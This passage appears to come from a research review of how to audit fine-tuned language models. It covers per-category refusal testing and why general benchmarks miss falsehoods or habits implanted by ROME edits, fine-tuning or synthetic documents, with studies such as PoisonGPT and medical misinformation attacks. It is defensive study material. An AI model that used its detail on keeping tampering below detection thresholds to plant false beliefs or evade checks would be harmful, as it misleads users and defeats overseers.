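Suppose that somebody does succeed. HEx-PHI has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. Say the parent complies with 5% of the requests in every category, and the fine-tuned model complies with 90% in one category and 5% in the other ten. Its overall compliance rate is

(30 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.05) / 330 = 42 / 330 ≈ 12.7%

An 85-point change in one category changes the total by 7.7 points. The change in the total equals the change in the category multiplied by that category's share of the test.

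A 7.7-point rise is about three and a half standard errors on a test of this size, so sampling noise would not hide it. But innocent customers' models can change by as much, as Fraser and colleagues' harmless fine-tunes did. A threshold loose enough to pass such models will also pass the unlocked one.

Adding categories to a test makes its overall rate less sensitive to the unlocking of any one of them. On SORRY-Bench, which has 44 categories, the same unlocking raises the overall rate by only 1.9 points, barely more than the standard error of the difference. If the test omits the unlocked category, the overall rate does not rise. This can easily happen, since lists of hazards differ. The 11 categories that Park and colleagues used include fraud, privacy violation and tailored financial advice, none of which is among the four kinds of content that Microsoft checks for in its customers' fine-tuned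 models.

Reporting each category separately solves most of this without any extra requests. If harmless training had weakened the model evenly, the 42 compliant replies in the example would be spread across the categories at about four each. In the unlocked model, 27 of them fall in one category and one or two in each of the others, a split too uneven to plausibly be due to chance.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Suppose a checker flags any model that complies with six or more of the 30 requests in any category. If the true compliance rate is still 5% in every category, this rule falsely flags fewer than 4% of models. The next table shows how often it detects a category whose true compliance rate has risen.

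| True compliance rate in the category | Chance of six or more compliant replies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 30% | 92% |
| 90% | over 99.9% |

Thirty requests in a hazard category are plenty to detect the change if the fine-tuned model complies with nearly all of them, adequate if it complies with a third, and nearly useless if its compliance rate has only risen from 5% to 10%.

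The rule also depends on the rest of the model being unchanged. If harmless training had lifted every category to 15%, the checker would flag about 98% of such models. It is safer to compare each category with the others in the same model, or with the same category in a matched control, and to look for one that stands out.

Dilution can also happen within a category. Park and colleagues' taxonomy splits illegal activity into drugs, weapons, human trafficking, cybercrime, and theft and robbery. If a test had six requests on each topic and somebody unlocked only one topic, the category's rate would rise from 5% to 22% and the total by 1.5 percentage points. The six-request rule would still catch this about four times in five, but only if the test includes requests on that topic. OpenAI's check on customers' fine-tuned models is well designed for narrow unlocking because it has a separate threshold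 for each of 13 categories, but it puts instructions for every kind of illicit act into one category.

OpenAI compares its new models with their predecessors in each category. Its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant uses an exact paired McNemar test. Both models get the same requests, and the test counts only those where one complied and the other didn't. If nothing has really changed, such switches are equally likely in either direction, so six switches, all towards compliance, would have a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. A checker looking at 11 categories should require more switches, and nine in the same direction would be enough. The unlocked category in the example would produce about 25. By this test, GPT-5.5 Instant differed from its predecessor only on gore and sexual content. A provider could apply the same test to a customer's model and its parent, as could someone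 who downloads a model, if the parent is available.

### Willingness and ability

A compliance rate, even when broken down by category, measures how often a model tries to help. The quality of that help depends on the model's capabilities, which fine-tuning can also change.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI separated removing refusals from training for ability in particular domains. Before it released gpt-oss, its researchers simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to 0% while keeping its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also trained versions for biology, with a web browser, and for cybersecurity, with a command line and 264 practice hacking challenges.

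The results differed greatly between biology and security. On a biology test of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. Human experts scored about 20%, and the model beat them after the fine-tuning. The other biology tests in the main set use harmless stand-in tasks that the released model seldom refused. The model stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. The released model never refused on the security tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores on them. Security training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model failed every exercise unless it received hints.

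If the security training had doubled the model's skill, a refusal test built from the same security tasks would still have recorded full compliance both before and after training. Conversely, anyone who took the zero on the biology test as a measure of ability would have concluded that the model knew nothing about biological threats, when it was just not answering.

A version trained only to stop refusing makes it possible to split the total change in a capability score s:

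s(domain-trained) − s(parent) = [s(anti-refusal) − s(parent)] + [s(domain-trained) − s(anti-refusal)]

The first bracket is ability the parent model already had but withheld, and the second is ability the domain training added. The anti-refusal version serves as a matched control. In biology, OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the gain to removing refusals and to the browser, so relatively little came from new knowledge.

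METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One urgent recommendation was to report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning and to distinguish failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for the anti-refusal version alone. It says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations.

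The security results from 2025 are now out of date, because models have become far more capable. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that the company had classed GPT-5.4 as "high" in cyber capability, and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned to refuse less and to have new abilities, such as analysing compiled software without the source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber, released a month later, differed from its parent mainly in being more permissive. A refusal test on security requests would probably show only that both models comply more than their parents. A capability test would be needed to show that GPT-5.4-Cyber had also learned new skills.

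Capability tests can also show that an unlocked model is less capable than its name suggests. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI gave the later GPT-5.6-Cyber the same overall "High" rating as its parent, and that it was better than its parent at a narrow offensive task but not at every related task.

These tests can err in either direction. A low score may mean that the tester didn't draw out what the model can do, while an early version of one of OpenAI's biology tests overestimated performance, and the company had to correct it and rerun every model. Classifying a model by its scores also requires a threshold. METR asked OpenAI to publish the criteria it uses to class a model as high-capability. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, but did not share them.

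A few harmful examples are enough to change a model's willingness to comply, so every fine-tuned model needs a compliance test for each hazard category. Capability tests are worth running mainly when a customer trains at length on material from a hazardous field. OpenAI needed specialist data and a great deal of computing to add serious new ability to a model, and often failed even then. A capability score is also meaningful only if the tester first gets the model to answer.

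## Why general benchmarks miss an implanted falsehood

Refusal tests do not measure a model's beliefs. General benchmarks do test facts, but they are a poor way to catch a model that has learned a false one. A general benchmark is a large fixed set of questions with known answers that measures broad knowledge or reasoning. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from anatomy to law. Such benchmarks work badly here partly because a single fact has little effect on the average, and partly because fine-tuning changes the score whether or not the training data is true.

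### How a false fact gets into a model

Researchers who edit a model's knowledge usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model edited from (vaccines, contain, antigens) to (vaccines, contain, microchips).

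ROME, a widely used editing method, treats part of one layer as a lookup table. When the model processes the word "vaccines", that layer computes a vector k and multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and the result makes "antigens" a likely continuation. ROME replaces W with a matrix W′ such that W′k makes "microchips" likely instead, while W′ gives nearly the same results as W for other inputs. ROME leaves the other layers unchanged, and a checker who has the parent model may be able to find the altered layer by comparing weights.

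Fine-tuning can also implant a falsehood by repeating it in the training data, as Slocum and colleagues' baking documents do. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on 1,800 documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left.

People who implant a false belief in a model usually want everything else in it to stay the same, whatever method they use. The better they succeed, the less general benchmarks can detect, because those benchmarks test everything except the implanted belief.

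### One answer in 14,042

If a false belief turns one right answer into a wrong one, the MMLU score falls by 1/14,042, or 0.007 percentage points. The standard error of a 70% score, worked out as for a compliance rate, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 14,042) ≈ 0.39 points

which is 54 times as large. The belief would have to spoil about 110 answers to move the score by two standard errors.

The same dilution that hides an unlocked hazard category also hides an implanted falsehood in a general benchmark, but it is far more severe. Tian and Rizoiu searched MMLU for "spleen" and "splenic" and found six questions, only two of which ask where the organ is. Those two make up one seven-thousandth of the test, whereas a single hazard category makes up an eleventh of HEx-PHI.

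After the false training, Tian and Rizoiu's model preferred the false answer on all 12 questions they had written about the spleen's position, but it still answered both of those MMLU questions correctly. A benchmark can therefore test the altered fact and still miss the change, because a model may give the false answer to one wording and the true answer to another.

A checker with a second model can reduce the noise by pairing the answers, as OpenAI does when it compares refusals. If one model alone is right on b questions and the other alone on c, then out of n questions

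difference = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

Tian and Rizoiu compared the model with the false spleen belief against one that had learned the true location from matching documents. Only the truthful model was right on 232 questions, and only the false one on 202. The difference is 0.21 points, with a standard error of 0.15. This comparison is more than twice as precise as a single score, but reaching two standard errors would still take a net loss of about 42 answers. Reading the 434 questions on which the models differed wouldn't reveal the false belief either, because they include none of the six spleen questions.

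### Edits that leave the scores alone

The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023), which used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the original developer's. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original model's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence by itself, since ToxiGen has nothing to do with moon landings, and Huynh and Hardouin worked for a company developing a product to prove where models come from.

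In a much better test, Chen and colleagues inserted false claims into five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and checked each edit with three questions. For the vaccine claim, these were the direct question "What do vaccines contain?", a reworded version, and a version that asks about immunizations. After ROME edits inserted commonsense claims into Llama3-8B, the model gave the false answer to 90%, 70% and 72% of these three kinds of question, up from 1%, 10% and 2%. Obscure technical claims were harder to insert, with success rates of 52%, 47% and 29%. Fine-tuning a single layer worked about as well as ROME on Llama3-8B but succeeded on only 29% and 35% of the direct questions for the two Mistral models.

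They then tested the edited Llama3-8B on GSM8K and three other benchmarks. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, NaturalQuestions has short factual ones, and NLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average accuracy over five edits of each kind, including edits that corrected the model's own mistakes.

| Edit to Llama3-8B | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
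| None | 62.4 | 35.8 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| False claim, ROME | 61.1 | 35.2 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| False claim, fine-tuning | 62.0 | 35.2 | 99.5 | 85.2 |
| Biased sentence, ROME | 62.0 | 35.9 | 99.6 | 85.4 |
| Correction, ROME | 59.9 | 35.9 | 99.4 | 84.8 |
| Correction, fine-tuning | 61.6 | 33.9 | 99.5 | 85.2 |

The largest drop after a harmful edit is 1.3 points. The largest drop in the table is 2.5 points, and it comes from edits that made the model more accurate. A threshold strict enough to catch the false claims would flag the corrections first. (The GSM8K scores are far above Kabir and Tiganj's for a newer Llama model of the same size, so the two studies must have scored the test differently.)

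*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with other false claims. After editing with ROME, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the false answer in 87% to 99% of cases. None of Llama3-8B's four general scores fell by more than 1.3 points after those edits. Inserting false claims by fine-tuning raised Llama3-8B's NaturalQuestions score from 33 to 38, so a checker who looked only for losses would have thought the model had improved. The paper's rows for biased sentences match Chen and colleagues' figures exactly, including the standard deviations, so only the other rows count as new evidence.

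Mao and colleagues also asked questions that an edit should not affect. After ROME edits, the models kept their original answers to only 41% to 50% of them. These questions are probably more closely related to the edited fact than BoolQ's are, which would explain why benchmark scores stayed flat. An edit may do a lot of damage to answers on related questions that disappears in an average over everything else. A checker who knew roughly which topic to examine could look for that damage, but a general benchmark doesn't identify the topic.

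General scores also stay roughly the same when fine-tuning plants a habit instead of a fact. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus ten in which a poem or story included a chosen item, such as the year 1997. With the most effective settings, 11 of the 12 models put the item into more than 70% of new poems. The item appeared in about 0.5% of answers on unrelated tasks.

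Sun and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model and its original on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. None of the three benchmarks includes writing a poem. Across the 36 pairs of model and benchmark, the average absolute change was 1.0 point. Nearly half of the scores went up, and the largest change, 3.4 points, was a gain. This comparison had no matched controls, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for even these small changes.

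### Medical models

Medicine is a fairer test because exams exist on the subject of the false claims. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) altered about 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false claims, and tested the method on 1,025 biomedical facts. One edit replaced the claim that insulin treats high blood sugar with the claim that it treats low blood sugar. The edited models favoured the false completions, even when given reworded prompts.

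Han and colleagues conclude that general performance did not suffer, but they base this on perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | the text before xᵢ) )

Perplexity is low when a model predicts the words or word pieces of an ordinary text well. A false belief about insulin changes the probabilities of a few words in a few sentences, so perplexity is even less sensitive to it than a benchmark score is.

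In their other experiment, they wrote 1,048 false statements, each tied to a question from the United States medical licensing exam, and inserted them into Llama-3 8B. The altered model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0% of the questions. A change that large is easy to notice, but it took a false statement for every question on the test, and 64% of the answers still stayed the same. Han and colleagues also used the same editing technique to weaken refusals, raising the share of harmful requests that got past Llama-3's safeguards from 2% to 58%, which any refusal test would catch.

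Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, trained models to give harmful patterns of advice instead of planting single false facts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on real patient notes paired with either sound or harmful recommendations, so each harmful model had a matched control. The model trained on sound advice recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients, while its harmful counterpart did so for 20.4%. The harmful models also recommended dangerous drug combinations more often (60.2% versus 0.5%), as well as MRI scans (97.0% versus 45.5%).

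The changes were much smaller on three medical question sets. The table shows how many points each harmful model gained or lost relative to its control.

| Harmful advice | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against vaccination | −3.1 | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| Dangerous drug combinations | −0.6 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Needless tests | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.7 |

Yang and colleagues call the scores similar, which understates the differences a little. The standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point on MedMCQA and 2.1 on PubMedQA, so the drops of 3.7 and 6.5 points are both more than three standard errors. Those errors account only for the choice of questions, though, and two fine-tunes on identical data can also score differently. Score drops are also a poor way to detect harmful fine-tuning. The model that ordered needless tests for nearly everyone beat its control on all three exams, and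 the model with the biggest drop on one exam changed little on the other two.

Reading a medical model's output is a more direct check. Tian and Rizoiu mention that Alber and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), assessed harm through a blinded clinical review of generated passages.

### Comparing with truthful training

Scores on a general benchmark can also drop sharply after training on false data, and a checker can mistake the cause. Tian and Rizoiu fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, to believe either that Beijing is the capital of Spain or that the spleen is on the right. They built a matching truthful dataset of the same size for each false one. The two spleen datasets contain the words "left" and "right" equally often, 1,979 times each. The table gives MMLU accuracy with the bare questions and, for the capital, also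 with five worked examples before each question.

| Altered fact | Parent | Truthful training | False training | False − parent | False − truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 77.35 | 73.28 | 72.97 | −4.39 | −0.31 |
| Spleen | 77.35 | 69.56 | 69.35 | −8.01 | −0.21 |
| Capital, five examples | 72.07 | 73.24 | 72.08 | +0.01 | −1.16 |

Most of the 4.39-point loss in the first row is forgetting, the general decline that often follows long training on narrow material. Training on truthful documents about Madrid lowered the score by about 4.1 points. The false content accounts for 0.31 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.86 to a gain of 0.24. A checker with only the parent for comparison could not separate these effects, and might conclude from the full loss, which is more than ten standard errors, that the customer had planted something.

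Breaking the score down by subject works well for hazard categories, but here it could make the mistake worse, because a drop in the relevant subject can look like evidence of the falsehood. After the false spleen training, the model's score on MMLU's anatomy questions fell from 106 out of 135 to 85, a drop of 16 percentage points, but the model that learned the true location scored 84.

Even a matched control doesn't give a conclusive answer. With five worked examples before each question, the model shows no change compared with its parent, but a clear loss of 1.16 points compared with the truthfully trained model. The result also depends on the training run. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with two more random seeds and got differences of −0.35 and +10.45. The second difference was so large because the truthful model in that pair had collapsed to 61.1%, so a checker who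 trained only that control would have concluded that the false belief about Beijing improved performance.

The order of the answer options also matters. On the moral scenarios questions, the difference between the false and truthful models ranged from −13.3 to +8.4 points depending on the order. Truthful training raised the share of MMLU questions on which the model picked option D from 24.2% in the parent to 40.6%. A careful comparison therefore needs several control runs and several answer orders. It estimates how much the false data reduced general ability, but does not identify the false belief or measure whether the model acts on it.

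### When a benchmark does move

Some narrow changes do show up on a benchmark, because they affect how a model answers a whole class of questions. Chen and colleagues inserted single stereotyped sentences, such as "Poor performer in math is female". On Llama3-8B, inserting them with ROME raised the share of questions that got the intended answer from 44% to 92% for gender stereotypes and from 15% to 100% for race.

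They then tested the edited models on BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one example, a woman and a man are late for a meeting, and the model has to give the secretary's gender. The unbiased answer is that it can't be determined. One inserted sentence about gender made Llama3-8B guess more often on questions about gender, and also about race, religion and sexual orientation. The edit presumably made the model more likely to judge individuals by their group, which nearly every BBQ question tests for. By contrast, the claim about microchips in vaccines affects only questions about vaccines.

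*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The researchers built about 800 models with planted behaviours, most of which depend on a trigger, and trained a control for each setup on the same data without the poisoned examples. On ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the planted models stayed within about 2.5% of their controls. On TruthfulQA, some of the models trained to write negatively about a subject or a named person differed from their controls by up to 10%.

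Whether TruthfulQA scores rose or fell depended on what the researchers had trained into the models. Models trained to stop refusing scored lower than their controls, and models trained to be negative scored higher. Perhaps a negative model is quicker to reject a popular claim, though Hughes and colleagues do not test this. A checker who treats a higher score as an improvement would pass the negative models, so the check has to flag both increases and decreases.

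Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders use such shifts to flag tampering. The size of the largest shifts is encouraging. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, far less than a 10-point shift. But defenders need a control model to measure the shift. The control in the study was trained without exactly the poisoned examples, and a provider who could identify those examples in a customer's dataset would not need a benchmark to detect tampering. Someone who downloads a model can rarely train such a control either, and *ToxScreen* itself assumes that the defender has no trusted reference model.

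A provider could use its many earlier customers' models in place of the control. If it records how much TruthfulQA scores changed in harmless fine-tunes of the same parent with similar amounts of data, it can flag a new model whose score change falls outside that range. How well this would work depends on how wide the range is, which nobody has published. Tian and Rizoiu's collapsed control suggests it could be wide.

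The alarm would also cover only some objectives. *ToxScreen* plants refusal removal, negative sentiment and the mislabelling of harmful prompts as safe, but no false facts. A single altered fact would have to change many TruthfulQA answers to be visible there, because one answer in 817 is worth only 0.12 points. A change that small is only slightly easier to detect than one changed answer on MMLU.

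False alarms matter because planted behaviours are probably rare among paying customers. Suppose one in 1,000 customer models has a planted behaviour, and a TruthfulQA threshold catches every such model but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag one real case and about 50 harmless ones. The threshold could be a sensible way to choose which models to question more closely, but a flag would be a bad reason to block a customer.

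## Testing whether a model holds a false belief

If a checker suspects that a model holds false beliefs about one topic, such as baking, the simplest test is to ask what temperature a cake needs and compare the answer with a cookbook. This often works because many tampered models give the false answer to a plain question. But some models repeat a false sentence and make little other use of it, and others answer the plain question correctly and then fail a task that depends on that answer. A checker needs several kinds of question to tell these cases apart.

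### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues, who implanted the false 450°F baking temperature, define belief depth as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from a model's original training. It has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim when challenged. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

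| Property | Test | What the checker does for the cake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Downstream task | Asks for a recipe web page, or code for a smart oven |
| Generality | Causal implication | Asks what heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs |
| Generality | Rough estimate | Asks what a bakery should budget for equipment maintenance |
| Robustness | Self-scrutiny | Warns the model that its recent training included a falsehood, then asks about cakes |
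| Robustness | Critique | Shows the model a text recommending 450°F and asks what is false in it |
| Robustness | Debate | Has a second model argue against 450°F for four turns |
| Representation | Probe | Runs a small classifier on the model's activations |

Indirect questions work for any claim with consequences. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model trained to believe that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025. A checker can ask this model whether astronomy textbooks will need updating in 2026. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adds a test in which the model judges its own outputs. A checker could adapt this by asking the model to grade two recipes that differ only in oven temperature.

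In most of the tests, a judge model compares each answer with descriptions of the true and the false version, and drops the answer if it fits neither clearly. With F answers that fit the false version and T that fit the true one,

belief rate = F / (F + T)

If the score is the share of false answers among only the true and false ones, a model that gave 80 vague answers, 15 false ones and 5 true ones would score 75%, the same as a model that gave 75 false answers and 25 true ones. A checker should therefore also report the number of vague answers.

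Slocum and colleagues ran these tests on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims, mostly implanting one at a time. The claims fall into four classes:

- nine egregious claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law
- five subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- five false events from before the model's training data ended, such as Kansas voters approving an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 that they in fact rejected
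- five events from after that date, such as the Syrian government crushing the uprising of December 2024

The cake claim is in the egregious class because the full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

They compared three ways of implanting each claim. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and kept the best one. For knowledge editing, they split the claim into single sentences and used AlphaEdit, which changes one layer's weights. The third was the synthetic document fine-tuning already described.

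### What the tests found

Prompting and synthetic documents affected answers to indirect questions, although egregious claims carried over less well to practical tasks. Knowledge editing mostly failed to carry over. This may be partly because editing methods are built to change one association at a time, and the claims were detailed stories. Chen and colleagues' edits, which changed single facts, did survive rewording. A checker who asked only indirect questions could therefore miss an edited fact that a direct question would reveal.

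The opposite mistake is to treat a model's answer to a direct question as a measure of how widely it applies the claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. Using more prompts barely changed the models' answers to direct questions, but it made the models much more likely to apply the claim when answering indirect ones.

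An answer can resemble an implanted claim without showing that the model believes it. One of the 24 claims is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. When Slocum and colleagues asked their models to improve a trading program, the knowledge-edited model mentioned Fibonacci levels but did not use the implanted claim. It mentioned them because real traders use these levels too. The model trained on synthetic documents cited the 2018 research of Dr. Elena Marconi, who exists only in the false story. Invented names and figures are much better evidence of a false belief than a general resemblance, particularly if the same ones recur across answers.

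The methods differed more in the robustness tests. Models prompted with a false claim often gave it up when a second model argued against it, while models trained on synthetic documents generally kept to it and argued back, citing details from the false story. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar gap. It describes a model trained on documents to accept false facts supplied in its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs still did not withstand several turns of push-back and were weaker than those of models trained on documents about a single claim.

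Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). None of them consistently reduced the false answers, and the model switched between the true and false answers partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

Showing a model contrary evidence is a poor test of whether it holds a false belief, because the test mostly measures how strongly the model follows the text it is given. The fine-tuned models gave far fewer false answers when a simulated web search returned the true account, but the parent model also gave many more false answers when the search returned the false account.

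### Plausible falsehoods survive

The egregious claims were the main exception. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text. Beliefs in subtle falsehoods and false events mostly survived the same test. Even a notice at the top of every training document stating that its contents were false weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

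A false claim is easier to implant if the parent already assigns it a higher probability. Slocum and colleagues gave the parent a choice between the true and false versions of each claim and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims in how well they held up once implanted (r² ≈ 0.6).

The probes showed the same pattern. A probe takes the activations h at the end of a statement and computes

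p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose w and b so that the formula gives the right verdict on statements whose truth they know. They fitted one on 200 general-knowledge statements. For most claims implanted by prompting or synthetic documents, it labelled the false version true and the true version false.

They then tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, into which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true claims. They fitted the probe on these claims and 20 untouched ones, leaving out one claim each time and testing the probe on it. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. It also needs implanted claims already labelled true or false, which someone checking an unknown model does not have.

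Challenging a model works best on claims that are already easy to recognise as false, such as inverse-cube gravity. A model that believes false results about a drug trial will defend them when challenged, so a confident defence is not evidence that a claim is true. To find such errors, the checker has to compare its answers with an outside source.

### Belief or role-play

A model may also act as if a claim were true without believing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* tested this with a false claim about honey spoiling. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, told only to pretend that the claim was true, scored 100% on all four measures from an earlier version of the belief tests. The model trained on 10,000 synthetic documents scored between 48% and 78%. The ordinary model still scored about 100% when the prompt also told it to examine its beliefs.

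Slocum and colleagues got a different result for scrutiny, since their pretending model did poorly when told to question its own reasoning. In situations where repeating the false claim would hurt someone, the pretending model also dropped many of the subtle claims and false events that the trained models kept.

The distinction matters less to a checker than to researchers, because a patient who gets the wrong dose is harmed whether or not the model believes the dose is right. But it does affect which questions to ask. In the same post, Llama went along with a false claim that bleach is a good sports drink unless the question made it very clear that the user was about to drink it undiluted. A checker who asks only about obvious emergencies could get correct answers from a model that misleads people in ordinary conversation.

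### When the answer and the decision come apart

Tian and Rizoiu measured how often a false answer leads to a false decision. In their game, Guess the Capital, eight cards each name a city, including a country's true capital and the false one taught in training. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, so any change in the pick must come from the model.

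They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each altered capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matched control on true statements. The table shows five of the eight models, with rates in percent.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Picks the false card, control | Picks the false card, false training | Game accuracy, control | Game accuracy, false training |
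|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

All eight models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but false picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. Direct questions would have flagged all of them but greatly overstated how often the falsehood decided the outcome.

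Part of the gap comes from the rule. Only four of the seven questions distinguish the true capital from the false one, and the false card usually needs at least three of those answers to win. The smallest model gave the false capital's answer on 42.4% of such questions. If the answers were independent, it would do so on three or four of them with probability

4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 21%

This ignores ties and the other six cards, but it is close to the 21.3% in the table. A rule that acted on a single answer would have let through more of the falsehood. But the model's preference had already fallen from 100% on direct questions to 42.4% on these questions before the rule was applied.

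The training text probably explains some of that fall. The Qwen2.5 models learned the false capitals from five sentence templates, whereas Slocum and colleagues used varied documents and found that this variety leads models to apply a claim when answering indirect questions. The Qwen2.5 models are also much smaller, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Counting only how often a model picks the false card misses much of the damage. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy but picked the false card only 10.3 points more often. When some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best match can be a third city. A checker should therefore look for any loss of accuracy compared with the control.

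The wording of an indirect question also matters. Tian and Rizoiu asked three Qwen models trained on false information 231 questions about the currency or continent of a country's capital. When asked for the answer alone, the models gave the currency or continent of the false capital once. When asked to name the capital first, they did so 63 times. The truthful controls never did so in either format. Asking a model to write down the intermediate fact is a simple way to reveal a false one.

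### Passing the question and failing the task

Training on half as many false statements changed the models' picks in the game even for some capitals that passed the direct question. In two small Qwen models, the true capital still scored higher than the false one in 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. Those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model's pick moved from the true to the false capital, and 12 of 18 for the larger model. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in an average of only 3 games for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

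The direct test missed these because it recorded only which capital scored higher. Let m be the average log-probability per token of the false capital minus that of the true one. The model's preference for the false capital is then

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

For the passing capitals in the smaller model, false training raised m from −18.4 to −0.15, which takes r from about one in 100 million to 46%. For the failing ones, m ended at +0.30, which puts r at 57%. Both groups had moved a long way, and the 50% pass mark happened to fall between their final values. A checker who can read a model's probabilities should compare m with the parent's value, because that would show the change long before the answer flips.

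A model repaired by training it on the true fact still needs indirect tests, because it can answer direct questions correctly and still fail the game. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, which had replaced the true statements with false ones, repaired models answered 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons correctly. Their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while truthful models given the same repair scored 88.4%. In another experiment, which had left the true statements in the training data, accuracy after the repair was 82.7%.

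### A story without its number

Real misinformation is rarely as simple as naming the wrong capital. Tian and Rizoiu also used Facebook posts that claimed police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. The researchers then asked each model 12 questions. Ten of these, such as a request for a short news brief, did not mention arson.

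| Training text | Answers claiming arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The total combines results that varied a lot between models. The three models trained on false posts made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers, while no control did so more than once. A checker who tested only the second model would have seen a difference of one or two answers from a control.

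Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a search for "183" would have missed eight of the false answers. To separate the effect of the number from that of the wording, Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the passages, pairing each count with each wording. Text about "arrests for arson" produced the arrest claim in 7 of 12 answers with the correct count of 24 and in 8 of 12 with 183. Text about charges never produced it, even with the wrong count. A checker therefore has to test the relationship a false story asserts as well as its figures.

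### Choosing what to test

All these tests require the tester to suspect a specific claim first, and someone could implant any number of false claims. General benchmarks don't help identify which claim to test, because one altered fact barely changes their scores. A provider can read the training data, but someone who downloads a model has to narrow the search in other ways.

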